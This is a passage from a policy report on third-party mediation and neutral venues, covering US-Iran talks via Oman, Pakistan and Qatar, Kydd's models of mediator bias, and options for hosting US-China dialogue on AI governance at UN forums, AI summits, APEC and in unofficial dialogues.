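Jake Sullivan, then an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, met Iranian officials in Muscat in July 2012, with little result. A more senior American team under William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, returned in March 2013 and indicated that Washington might accept limited uranium enrichment in Iran as part of a wider deal. The Omanis provided what this report calls good offices. They hosted the talks and assured each side that the other had authority to talk, but left the bargaining to the two delegations.

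The talks sped up only after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president that June. In November, Iran signed an interim agreement in Geneva with the United States and five other powers. A full agreement followed in 2015.

Oman lies across the Strait of Hormuz from Iran and would suffer in any war there. It also hoped to import Iranian gas through a pipeline that was never built. The secrecy that protected the talks caused trouble later. Israel and Saudi Arabia resented learning about them so late, and France objected in Geneva to a draft it had not helped to write. Oman had helped the two governments meet but had no means of holding either to the 2015 agreement, and President Trump took the United States out of it in 2018.

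### The talks between the United States and Iran, 2025–2026

Oman mediated again when the United States and Iran resumed nuclear talks in April 2025. Its foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, carried messages between delegations in separate rooms, and the two sides held five rounds in Muscat and Rome. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before a sixth was scheduled, and American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites later that month.

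Oman tried again to mediate in early 2026, with rounds in Muscat and Geneva. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, days after the last round. The parties had not agreed on how much uranium, if any, Iran could enrich, and Oman had no influence over the decision to attack. After two wars that began during negotiations, Iranian officials had good reason to distrust the next invitation to talks, and Oman could not promise them that it would not happen again.

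Pakistan and Qatar led the mediation between the United States and Iran after the war began, with some results. Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) lists a ceasefire in April, a memorandum of understanding in June and talks at the United Nations in September. Switzerland hosted a round in June but did not mediate. Pakistan was the lead mediator there, with Qatar's support, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pakistan at the Center of US-Iran Peace Talks in Switzerland* (2026).

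Both mediators had a lot at stake because Qatar exports its gas through the Strait of Hormuz and Pakistan shares a border with Iran. They also gained standing in Washington. A US envoy credited both countries and called a deal "very close", according to Hilotin (2026), *US envoy pushes for 'timeout', credits Qatar, Pakistan*.

By the autumn the talks were stuck, mainly over control of the strait. Reuters' *Iran, Qatari mediators hold third day of talks to end US-Iran war* (2026) reported that Iranian negotiators met Qatari mediators in Doha for at least three days around the start of November. On 26 November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the Qataris and Pakistanis were still passing "ideas and suggestions" between the two sides, according to APA's *Iran’s FM* (2026). On 6 December the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan described the two mediators as still seeking a quick deal.

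Mediators can also become attached to their own work. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, called the June memorandum, which bears Islamabad's name, the only route to a settlement, according to EconoTimes' *Pakistan Says It Will Continue Efforts to Restart U.S.-Iran Talks* (2026). That may be right, but a government would be likely to say the same of any document it had brokered. Egypt was meanwhile pursuing a regional effort separate from the main mediation, according to Libnanews' *Iran–États-Unis* (2026). When several intermediaries are at work, a party that dislikes one proposal can wait for another.

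### Why a mediator who only wants peace may not be believed

Pakistan, Algeria and Oman all had interests of their own, and the rivals accepted them anyway. A well-known political science model, from *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003), suggests that a mediator must have some bias for a country to believe its warning that an opponent will fight unless given a concession.

The model has three players. Country A is content with what it holds, country B may not be, and the mediator has some information about B. A proposes how the two countries should divide something worth 1, and B either accepts or fights. The numbers below are Kydd's, and the results follow from his formulas.

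A currently holds 0.6 and B holds 0.4. If they fight, A has a 40% chance of winning everything, but loses 0.3 from the fighting, win or lose. B has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects 0.6 from a war minus its own loss from the fighting. That loss could be anything from 0 to 0.4 with equal probability, and only B knows it. If it is below 0.2, B would rather fight than keep its present share. A therefore thinks there is an even chance that B is ready to fight.

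The mediator receives a hint, right 60% of the time, about which kind of opponent B is, and then reports to A. A's best proposal is to keep 0.50 if it believes that B probably won't fight, and about 0.42 if it believes that B probably will.

War also reduces the mediator's payoff by 0.3. A mediator who only wants peace does not care how A and B divide the prize, while one who shares A's interests also gains whatever A gains. The table gives each mediator's expected payoff, assuming A believes the report.

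| What the mediator has learned | Its report | Chance of war | Payoff if it only wants peace | Payoff if it shares A's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B probably won't fight | Honest | 20% | −0.060 | 0.420 |
| B probably won't fight | False | 3.3% | −0.010 | 0.406 |
| B probably will fight | Honest | 5% | −0.015 | 0.401 |
| B probably will fight | False | 30% | −0.090 | 0.380 |

The mediator who only wants peace does best by telling A that B will fight, whatever it has learned, because the warning makes A more generous. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning. The mediator who shares A's interests does best by being honest whether or not B will fight. It would ask A for a concession only if it thought one was necessary.

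Kydd measures bias as the weight a mediator puts on A's share, where 0 means it doesn't care about that share and 1 means it cares as much as A does. With these numbers, the mediator is honest only if its bias is between 0.78 and 1.38. A less biased mediator exaggerates the danger to get a deal, and a more biased one understates the danger to protect A's share.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and General Galtieri replied that the British would not fight. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia leaned towards Serbia, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a rival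 account in which Russia had already stopped backing Milošević and the invasion threat mattered little.

In the worked case, an honest mediator does not make war less likely, although Kydd concludes that mediators can reduce the likelihood of conflict by supplying information. Without a mediator, A would keep 0.45 and face a 12.5% chance of war. With an honest mediator, the chance is 20% after one report and 5% after the other, and the two reports are equally likely, so the average is still 12.5%. A's expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.406 to 0.410, because its proposals fit its opponent better.

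The model also assumes that the mediator knows something A does not. If the mediator's only source is B, B will bluff to the mediator just as it would to A. Kydd answers that some mediators do their own research or have intelligence services. But Beardsley (2013) writes in *Using the Right Tool for the Job* that third parties who only supply information often struggle to learn anything new or to convey it credibly.

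### When a less biased mediator does better

Kydd later studied a different problem and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In this problem, each rival would like to keep an agreement but fears that the other will cheat, and the two are not bargaining over a prize. Kydd (2005) sets out the payoffs in *The Honest Broker*, the working paper behind the published article.

If both sides keep the agreement, each gets 1, and if both break it, each gets 0. If only one side cheats, it gets a gain whose size only it knows, and the other side suffers a loss. Suppose the loss is 1 and one country would gain 0.5 by cheating. That country does best to keep the agreement only if it thinks the other side is at least two-thirds likely to keep it too. Two governments that both prefer a working agreement can therefore fail to get one.

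A mediator that knows something about each side's past conduct could reassure them. Suppose that one side will certainly keep the agreement once someone has vouched for the other. A mediator that values only cooperation gains something if the agreement works and loses nothing if it fails, so it will vouch for anybody. If the mediator gains 1 from success but loses 2 when either side is cheated, it will vouch for a country only when it thinks the chance of good behaviour is above two in three, so its endorsement is informative.

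A mediator biased towards one side fails for a different reason. It can honestly warn the side it favours about the rival, but it would not mind the rival being cheated, so the rival has no reason to trust its reassurances about the favoured side. The final version, Kydd (2006), concludes that mediators can build trust in a single encounter only if they care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome and would not lose too much from conflict. A mediator that expects to work again also has a reputation to protect, which can make up for limited bias or indifference.

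The two results are compatible because they concern different messages. A warning that the opponent will fight is more believable from a friend, while an assurance that the opponent will keep its word is more believable from a mediator who would dislike seeing either side cheated.

Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. In Kydd's 2003 paper, an unbiased mediator has no preference between possible settlements. Rauchhaus, whose work the 2005 paper discusses, calls a mediator neutral if its preferred outcome lies between the two sides' offers, and finds that such a mediator can be believed. A more recent theoretical paper, *Biased Mediation*, argues that rivals will accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too great, and that the mediator can then be as effective as an unbiased one.

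### What the statistics show

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on wars and armed crises. Burcu Savun's 2008 study of international mediation attempts since 1945 found that mediators were more likely to succeed if they had information about the two sides, and also if they were biased. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) explains that Savun separates absolute bias, a mediator's leaning towards one side taken alone, from relative bias, which compares its ties to both. Qatar, for example, has close ties to the United States, so its absolute bias would look large to anyone who ignored its ties to Iran.

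Research on civil wars gives conflicting results on whether biased mediators are effective. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, reports that in data from 1989 to 2003, mediators biased towards the government were particularly effective in bringing about settlements. Svensson's explanation is that the government fears rebels will exploit the recognition a deal gives them, and a mediator on its side can ease that fear. Beber, by contrast, treats mediation by biased third parties as relatively ineffective. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* finds that groups of mediators have an advantage when some lean towards each side, because both the rebels and the government then have someone to protect them.

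These results from civil wars are a poor guide to talks between Washington and Beijing. Savun's finding about information is more relevant, because the need for information does not depend on the kind of conflict.

Mediation seems to help rivals agree. Kydd cites a study by William Dixon of 640 disputes between states, which linked mediation to peaceful resolution, and Barbara Walter's finding that governments and rebels were 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator. But the agreements may not last. In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) used international crises from 1918 to 2001 to test whether mediation's effects differ in the short and long run. In the short run, a mediator helps the parties find terms. But a mediator can also create artificial incentives to settle, and when the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement may be less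 durable than one they had reached alone.

A mediator's style also matters. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles in crises over the same period: helping the parties communicate, proposing terms, and applying pressure or rewards. Applying pressure or rewards had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement. Helping them communicate did the most to reduce tension after the crisis.

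In one example from Beardsley's 2013 essay, outsiders pushed hard for the 1993 Arusha Accords in Rwanda and promised peacekeepers. The peacekeeping force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected, and extremists excluded from the peace process went on to commit genocide. In another example, from the Indonesian province of Aceh, former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari had no means of pressure but helped the government and the rebels reach an agreement with concessions from both. The 2004 tsunami and the army's recent gains had already given them reasons to settle. Beardsley's rule of thumb is to reserve pressure for stopping mass bloodshed and to use a lighter touch when the aim is a peace that lasts without outside help.

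Mediators tend to get the hardest disputes, and this selection effect complicates the finding on durability. Beardsley's doctoral dissertation, *Politics by Means Other than War* (2006), covers selection bias and a method called bivariate probit. The method estimates two equations together, one for whether a dispute gets a mediator and one for how it ends, and allows for hidden factors that affect both. It works best when the researcher can find something that influences whether a mediator steps in but does not otherwise affect the outcome, which is rare in diplomacy.

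The timing of the breakdowns gives some support to Beardsley's explanation, which predicts that mediated agreements weaken as the mediator's attention moves elsewhere. If they failed only because the disputes were difficult, they should be fragile from the start. But a difficult dispute could also stay quiet while an outsider is watching and flare up later. It is fair to conclude that pressure from a mediator is risky for an agreement meant to last, but not to put a number on that risk.

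### Is there work for a mediator on AI?

No government appears to have publicly offered to mediate between the United States and China on AI in 2025 or 2026, and neither country seems to have asked for a mediator. They already talk directly, so the conditions that made Pakistan, Algeria and Oman useful as intermediaries are missing.

An offer would also meet objections. An American administration wary of global governance would see an outsider drafting terms as a step towards it. Beijing wants more countries involved through the United Nations, which is different from inviting one of them into a private negotiation. Both governments would have to discuss their most advanced systems in front of a third party whose companies and intelligence services would like to learn about those systems.

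The two governments may still be unable to do some tasks alone. Of these, carrying messages in a crisis is the easiest to arrange. Direct lines can go unanswered for political reasons. During the balloon dispute of February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. If this happened during an AI incident, a government that refused a call might still read a note from a third country, because accepting one would not look like a concession.

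Zhou's reply of late 1970 took several weeks to reach the White House through Pakistan, but a warning about a malfunctioning AI system might be useless after a few hours. To send such warnings through a third party, the two governments would have to name the messenger beforehand, agree on a written format and test the route. The messenger would need to be able to reach, at any hour, the officials who handle AI incidents. This arrangement takes little effort and commits nobody to anything, so it is the best of the available uses for a third party, though it would fail if one side had decided to ignore the messages.

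Establishing technical facts is harder. Suppose that an AI agent running in one country damages a power company's network in the other, and the first government says that the agent malfunctioned. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the denial proves nothing. A third party that wants to prevent a confrontation would also be inclined to call the damage an accident, so under Kydd's first model nobody should take its word for it.

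But an AI incident, unlike a country's willingness to fight, may leave evidence that others can examine. Investigators can read an agent's logs and sometimes run the same model again in the same conditions. If American and Chinese specialists can both check the evidence, the third party's preferences matter much less, and its job would be closer to running a laboratory than to mediating. However, logs can be incomplete or forged, and rerunning a model does not always reproduce its earlier behavior.

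The third party would also need its own information about each side's AI systems. Chinese companies publish the weights (the numerical values that make a model work) of many of their models, so outsiders can test those models without permission. Most leading American models are closed, and outsiders can examine them in depth only with the company's consent. A third party that knew one side's systems much better than the other's would have trouble appearing fair.

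A mediator's help would matter most in verification, which means checking that each side keeps its promises, but that help is also hardest to get there. Kydd's second model covers distrust about cheating. A country desperate for good relations between its two largest trading partners, as many Asian and European countries are, might certify good behaviour too readily. Gulf states that need American licences for their AI chips would have to convince Beijing that they could report a finding Washington disliked. The best candidate would be harmed if either side cheated and would expect to do this kind of work again.

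Algeria's role in 1981 suggests keeping the third party's task narrow. Algeria had to confirm that 52 people had left Iran, not judge whether Iran was trustworthy. In an AI agreement, a third party could similarly confirm that a named model had gone through an agreed test before its release, or that a government had submitted a sealed incident report by a deadline. The two sides could open the reports later if they disagreed about who had known what. These checks would not reveal a model that neither government had declared, so they could support only modest promises.

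The two governments might also each choose a third party they trust and require the two to publish a joint finding. Research on balanced mediation gives some support for this, although that research is about civil wars. The two third parties might also disagree along the same lines as the governments that chose them.

It therefore makes sense to arrange a standby messenger, and technical experts with a written, limited mandate, before an accident happens. The case for a mediator who proposes terms is weak, because Washington and Beijing can already exchange proposals and no outsider is likely to have better ones. Even if a third country could put pressure on both, Beardsley's work suggests that such pressure would be a poor foundation for a dialogue meant to last for years.

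The case for a mediator would be stronger if the two governments agreed on a limit that both wanted to keep but could not verify themselves. By December 2026 they had announced only "minimum guardrails" and a general understanding about the role of humans in military decisions. They would have to put their commitments in writing before asking anyone to verify them.

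## International organisations and AI summits as hosts

In 1954, American and Chinese diplomats began talking in Geneva because both governments had sent delegations to the same international conference. Today their officials attend many of the same meetings, at the United Nations, at AI summits and in economic groups such as APEC and the G20. Any of these could provide an occasion and political cover for a small American–Chinese exchange. The economic summits have done so repeatedly, but the meetings devoted to AI do not seem to have produced any official bilateral talks.

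### The weapons talks in Geneva

The main UN forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, including the United States and China. The parties have discussed these weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years. They meet in Geneva, where the UN's disarmament work is based, so they did not have to choose a host.

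The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided over a review conference that opened on 16 November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

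But the convention works by consensus, so one state can stop all the others. Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how delegates weakened the draft. By Thursday evening, they had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the planned treaty became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and within two hours that phrase and the word "negotiate" had disappeared. The parties gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

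The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists mostly blamed Russia and the United States for the result. China has supported a ban in the past, but defined the banned weapons so narrowly that few real systems would qualify.

The delegates in Geneva were still arguing when Bessent announced the understanding with China on human involvement in military AI. The United States could consistently accept that understanding and oppose the Geneva proposal, because the understanding was informal and the proposal would have led to a treaty. But the timing suggests that the United States will accept a principle in private with China while refusing to let 127 other governments make it law.

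The convention's experts will meet in Geneva over the next two years, which gives arms control diplomats from the United States and China a reason to be there. They could easily hold a private meeting about military AI during the sessions. They should not try to bring the result into the convention, where Russia could block it. These diplomats specialise in the laws of war, so they could not do much of the work on testing models or defining incidents.

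### The UN's research institute and its new AI dialogue

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also in Geneva, does not administer a treaty or have to wait for consensus. Its director, Robin Geiss, spoke at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 30 June 2026. Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Geiss considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. Geiss instead suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds that scientists would define, and wanted the United States and China to discuss it.

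UNIDIR could bring scientists together to draft the thresholds without asking either government to negotiate under UN supervision. Its events already attract people who work on the subject. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with a veteran of unofficial American–Chinese dialogues, was recorded alongside a UN conference on AI and security. But UNIDIR cannot require officials to attend.

Broad participation is a problem for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly created it, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reported that six months of consultations had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was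 help for poorer countries, while most other groups put safety first.

At the first UN Global Dialogue, the United States was represented by Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to remain the main channel and said countries should be free to choose AI products without taking sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The two officials were not senior enough to settle much with each other, and neither government has reported a bilateral meeting at the event.

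The second session will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third. Meeting in New York would not give the two governments a third-country venue, but the Chinese delegation would be in a UN building where China has the same rights as the United States. That could matter if relations were too tense for an ordinary visit.

The UN has added another forum on military AI, according to *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026). Each new forum means more travel for officials and more speeches, which the same few specialists usually have to write.

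### AI summits, civilian and military

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat. A government volunteers to host each one, chooses the theme and the guests, and leads the drafting of a declaration. The host therefore influences the substance of the summit as well as providing the venue. A country that held American–Chinese talks beside its own summit would have to keep these two roles separate.

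Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite objections from his own party. Chinese vice minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui shared the stage with American commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, and both governments signed the declaration. But Sunak kept part of the second day for a smaller group, and China was not among the governments that backed a plan there for testing new models. Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. The summit may have made that agreement a little easier, though officials had been preparing the presidents' meeting for months.

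South Korea and Britain held the next summit in May 2024, a week after the official American–Chinese talks in Geneva. China attended the ministers' session but didn't sign their statement.

In Paris in February 2025, the positions were reversed. China, represented by Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, signed the French text, and the United States, represented by Vice President JD Vance, refused. Vance used his speech to warn other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. He was addressing leaders who were deciding whose technology to buy, so he had much more reason to compete with China than to be seen talking to Zhang.

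In February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi AI summit's declaration, which was voluntary and committed them to little. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, nevertheless said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

A separate series of conferences deals with responsible military AI. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. In The Hague, the American under secretary of state Bonnie Jenkins promoted a separate American declaration on military AI, while the Chinese representative, Tan Jian, urged countries to work through the United Nations and not to seek absolute military advantage.

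| Meeting | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on AI risks | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Endorsed |
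| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Sources disagree about whether China supported the 2023 text on military AI from The Hague. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report, does not list China as a supporter of either earlier military text, but the Dutch government's 2023 list of supporters includes China.

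In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, but includes neither the United States nor China. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted more than 50 supporters for the first conference's text and more than 60 for the second's. It considers it unclear whether there will be a fourth conference, so it would be unwise to plan an American–Chinese meeting around one.

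The A Coruña text contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. Nine months after the United States and China declined to endorse it, their presidents reached their own understanding about humans and military AI, by Bessent's account. A government's refusal to sign a summit text is therefore weak evidence about what it would accept from its rival, since it may object to the other signatories, the wording, or signing anything at a summit.

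The table also gives no sign that American allies are unacceptable as hosts. China endorsed texts in Britain, the Netherlands and France and declined others in South Korea and Spain, and all five countries are US allies. The content of the texts and the state of relations at the time probably explain more than the host country does.

### APEC and the G20

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 members, makes no binding rules and was not created to discuss AI. Yet the American and Chinese presidents have met around each of its last four summits: near San Francisco in 2023, in Lima in 2024, in South Korea in 2025 and in Shenzhen in 2026. Every meeting except the one in South Korea produced something on AI.

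APEC works well as a venue for United States–China talks because leaders attend in person and everyone expects them to hold private meetings. Members take turns hosting, so neither government has to ask the other for an invitation unless one of them is the host.

APEC itself has contributed much less. In October 2025 Trump met Xi in South Korea and flew home before the leaders' summit began. Dawn (2025) reported that Xi used the summit to promote a new international AI organisation, and that the members approved an agreement on AI. For the United States and China, APEC was mostly a place to agree a trade truce, although Leif-Eric Easley, a professor in Seoul, argued in The Tribune's *'Need to unite for shared prosperity'* that it should be "more than a venue for a trade war truce".

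Disputes between the United States and China can also disrupt the larger meeting. In 2018 APEC failed to issue a joint statement because the two countries disagreed about trade. In Shenzhen their presidents again differed over how to govern AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

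The G20, a group of large economies, offers the same kind of cover. Trump and Xi met alongside its 2019 summit in Osaka, where G20 leaders also welcomed non-binding principles on AI, and Biden and Xi met alongside the 2022 summit in Bali. The G20 is less reliable than APEC because either leader may stay away, and a quarrel between the host and either the United States or China can prevent the two leaders from meeting there for a year. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit over a dispute with South Africa, and Xi sent his premier.

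In 2027, Vietnam is due to host the APEC summit and Britain the G20 summit. Both are third countries, whereas the United States and China chaired the two groups the year before. If the exchange of state visits breaks down, the two presidents could still meet at either summit.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement there to create the organisation, which will have its headquarters in the city. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

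The organisation had 38 founding members by November. China was the first to approve the agreement, through its legislature's standing committee, and the organisation was still preparing to operate fully, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It has a treaty, an address and a sponsor, but so far offers little else that a delegation could use.

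The founding agreement of the new intergovernmental AI cooperation organisation promises an independent body that upholds the UN Charter and makes AI beneficial, safe and fair. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the signing. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, said the organisation was outside the UN system and described it as part of China's effort to shape global technology governance. Xi Jinping presented it as "a major move by China" to answer the call of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

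A neutral host should give both rivals the same standing, and neither should have to endorse the other's project by attending. WAICO meets neither condition. China proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters, while the United States is not a member. If an American delegation met Chinese officials at the headquarters, it would give WAICO the recognition Beijing has been seeking, even though the US president rejects global governance of AI.

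WAICO's location in Shanghai is not the obstacle, since American officials could meet their counterparts in a hotel there as part of an ordinary exchange of visits, just as Chinese officials went to a bank in New York. The UN has its headquarters in New York, and China uses it without embarrassment because both countries are permanent members of the Security Council with the same veto. WAICO could become more acceptable if its staff proved independent and a mixed group of countries joined, but this would take years and the United States would have to want it.

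Participants in a July forum summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing AI models openly.

### Bodies led by the United States and its allies

Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, fails the same test. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories by the end of June. In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). China would reasonably assume that the signatories mainly had it in mind, so a Chinese delegation would not meet under Pax Silica, just as an American one would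 not meet at WAICO.

The declaration also matters because its signatories include Singapore, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all plausible hosts for American–Chinese talks. Signing does not rule them out. China has worked with many governments that side with Washington on some issues, and South Korea has a useful record as a venue for trade talks, as Qatar does as a mediator. But a signatory should ask Beijing privately whether the signature is a problem before it offers to host.

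Governments do not divide neatly into two camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. No European Union member signed the San Francisco text, and Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) described European reluctance to go along with American plans.

The G7, a group of rich democracies, has dealt more directly with the subject but would be no better as a host. At its June summit in Évian, France, leaders and technology executives discussed sharing information about AI incidents, which is also the purpose of the new American–Chinese channel. France invited five other countries, including India and Brazil, but not China. The United States and its partners also built the international network of government AI safety institutes without a Chinese member. These groups can work out definitions and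 test methods for American officials to take to a meeting with China, but they are poorly suited to hosting it.

### What a larger meeting adds and what it costs

A multilateral meeting gives officials from both countries an ordinary reason to be in the same city. Neither side has to explain the trip, and if private talks go badly, each can say it came for the conference. The date is also fixed, so a government that wants to avoid its rival has to skip an event it may value for other reasons.

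A summit gives American and Chinese officials less cover for a private meeting than it appears to, because hundreds of journalists attend and will notice officials who leave the conference hall together. It would be safer to meet a day before or after the main event, at either government's mission. American and Soviet negotiators held private sessions at their Geneva missions for years.

The other countries present also put pressure on US–China talks. Guterres told the Shanghai conference in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Many governments agree, and would resent learning that the two strongest AI powers had settled an issue in a separate meeting at the same event. The organisers may feel the same way, since a UN official who has spent months persuading 193 countries that AI belongs to all of them is unlikely to welcome talks restricted to two.

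Any bilateral deal will eventually need other countries, since AI incidents cross borders and other countries build models too, which is a reason to pursue multilateral talks. But progress in those talks also depends on cooperation between the United States and China. The forum participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving openly released models.

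Most summit delegations go home within two or three days. That is long enough to confirm something officials have already prepared, or for two people who should know each other to meet, but too short to decide which failures of an AI system deserve a warning. The officials who will run the incident channel also do not normally attend summits, so each government would have to add them to its delegation.

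The 2027 AI summit in Geneva could suit a modest first meeting between US and Chinese specialists. Both governments attended the previous four summits and will probably send people to this one, and both already have missions in the city. The specialists could meet there for a day, separately from the summit and its declaration, and agree on dates for longer sessions elsewhere.

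## Unofficial dialogues on AI and who convenes them

American and Chinese specialists had been discussing military AI for more than four years before their governments held official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Think tanks and universities convened these unofficial discussions, and foundations paid for them. Supporters of such talks often point to the Cold War, when two series of private conferences brought influential Americans and Soviets together.

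### Pugwash and Dartmouth

The first Pugwash conference took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, Canada. Twenty-two scientists, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China, came to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The organisers had planned to meet in India but dropped that plan during the Suez crisis. They instead accepted a 1955 offer from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist from Pugwash, to pay everyone's expenses if they met there.

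Eaton's support soon became awkward. He accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and the staff of a US Senate subcommittee attacked the conferences as helpful to Soviet propaganda. The scientists looked for money elsewhere.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influence on the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty on missile defences and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, but the documents support a narrower claim. In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. In a letter to President Kennedy dated 19 December, Nikita Khrushchev offered to put three such stations on Soviet territory. But Kennedy wanted inspectors as well, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it needed no stations. The Soviet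 government may also have sent its scientists to London to try out an offer it was already considering.

The influence of unofficial dialogues on missile defence limits is harder to trace. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, two American scientists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected that argument in 1967, and the two governments did not limit missile defences until 1972. The scientists may have begun to change minds in Moscow, but the main bargain was negotiated through Kissinger's back channel.

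One of the best-documented efforts to come out of Pugwash failed. At a meeting in Paris in 1967, a French scientist offered to visit Hanoi with a friend who knew Ho Chi Minh. Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, passed messages between the two Frenchmen and the Johnson administration for several months, but North Vietnam did not agree to talks.

The Dartmouth Conferences began in 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, organised them with President Eisenhower's encouragement and invited writers, businesspeople and former officials as well as scientists. The Ford Foundation funded them at first, and the Kettering Foundation did so later. The meetings alternated between the United States and the Soviet Union, so they depended on both governments for visas.

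Cousins became a go-between after the October 1962 meeting, which coincided with the Cuban missile crisis. In April 1963 he visited Khrushchev and, at Kennedy's request, assured him that a misunderstanding about test inspections had been honest. The conference had helped Cousins make the contacts he needed, but it was not itself a negotiation. In 1993 members of a Dartmouth working group started unofficial talks among the factions in Tajikistan's civil war. Some participants later joined the official negotiations, which produced a peace agreement in 1997.

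In both series, the influence that can be documented came mostly through individuals with access to a government. Published statements mattered much less.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua series

The longest-running unofficial dialogue series on AI and national security grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019. Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), about talks between the United States and China. Xiao Qian of CISS described how the series began in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings discussion among participants. Brookings and CISS held the first round in October 2019 and had held 14 by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues,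 2026).

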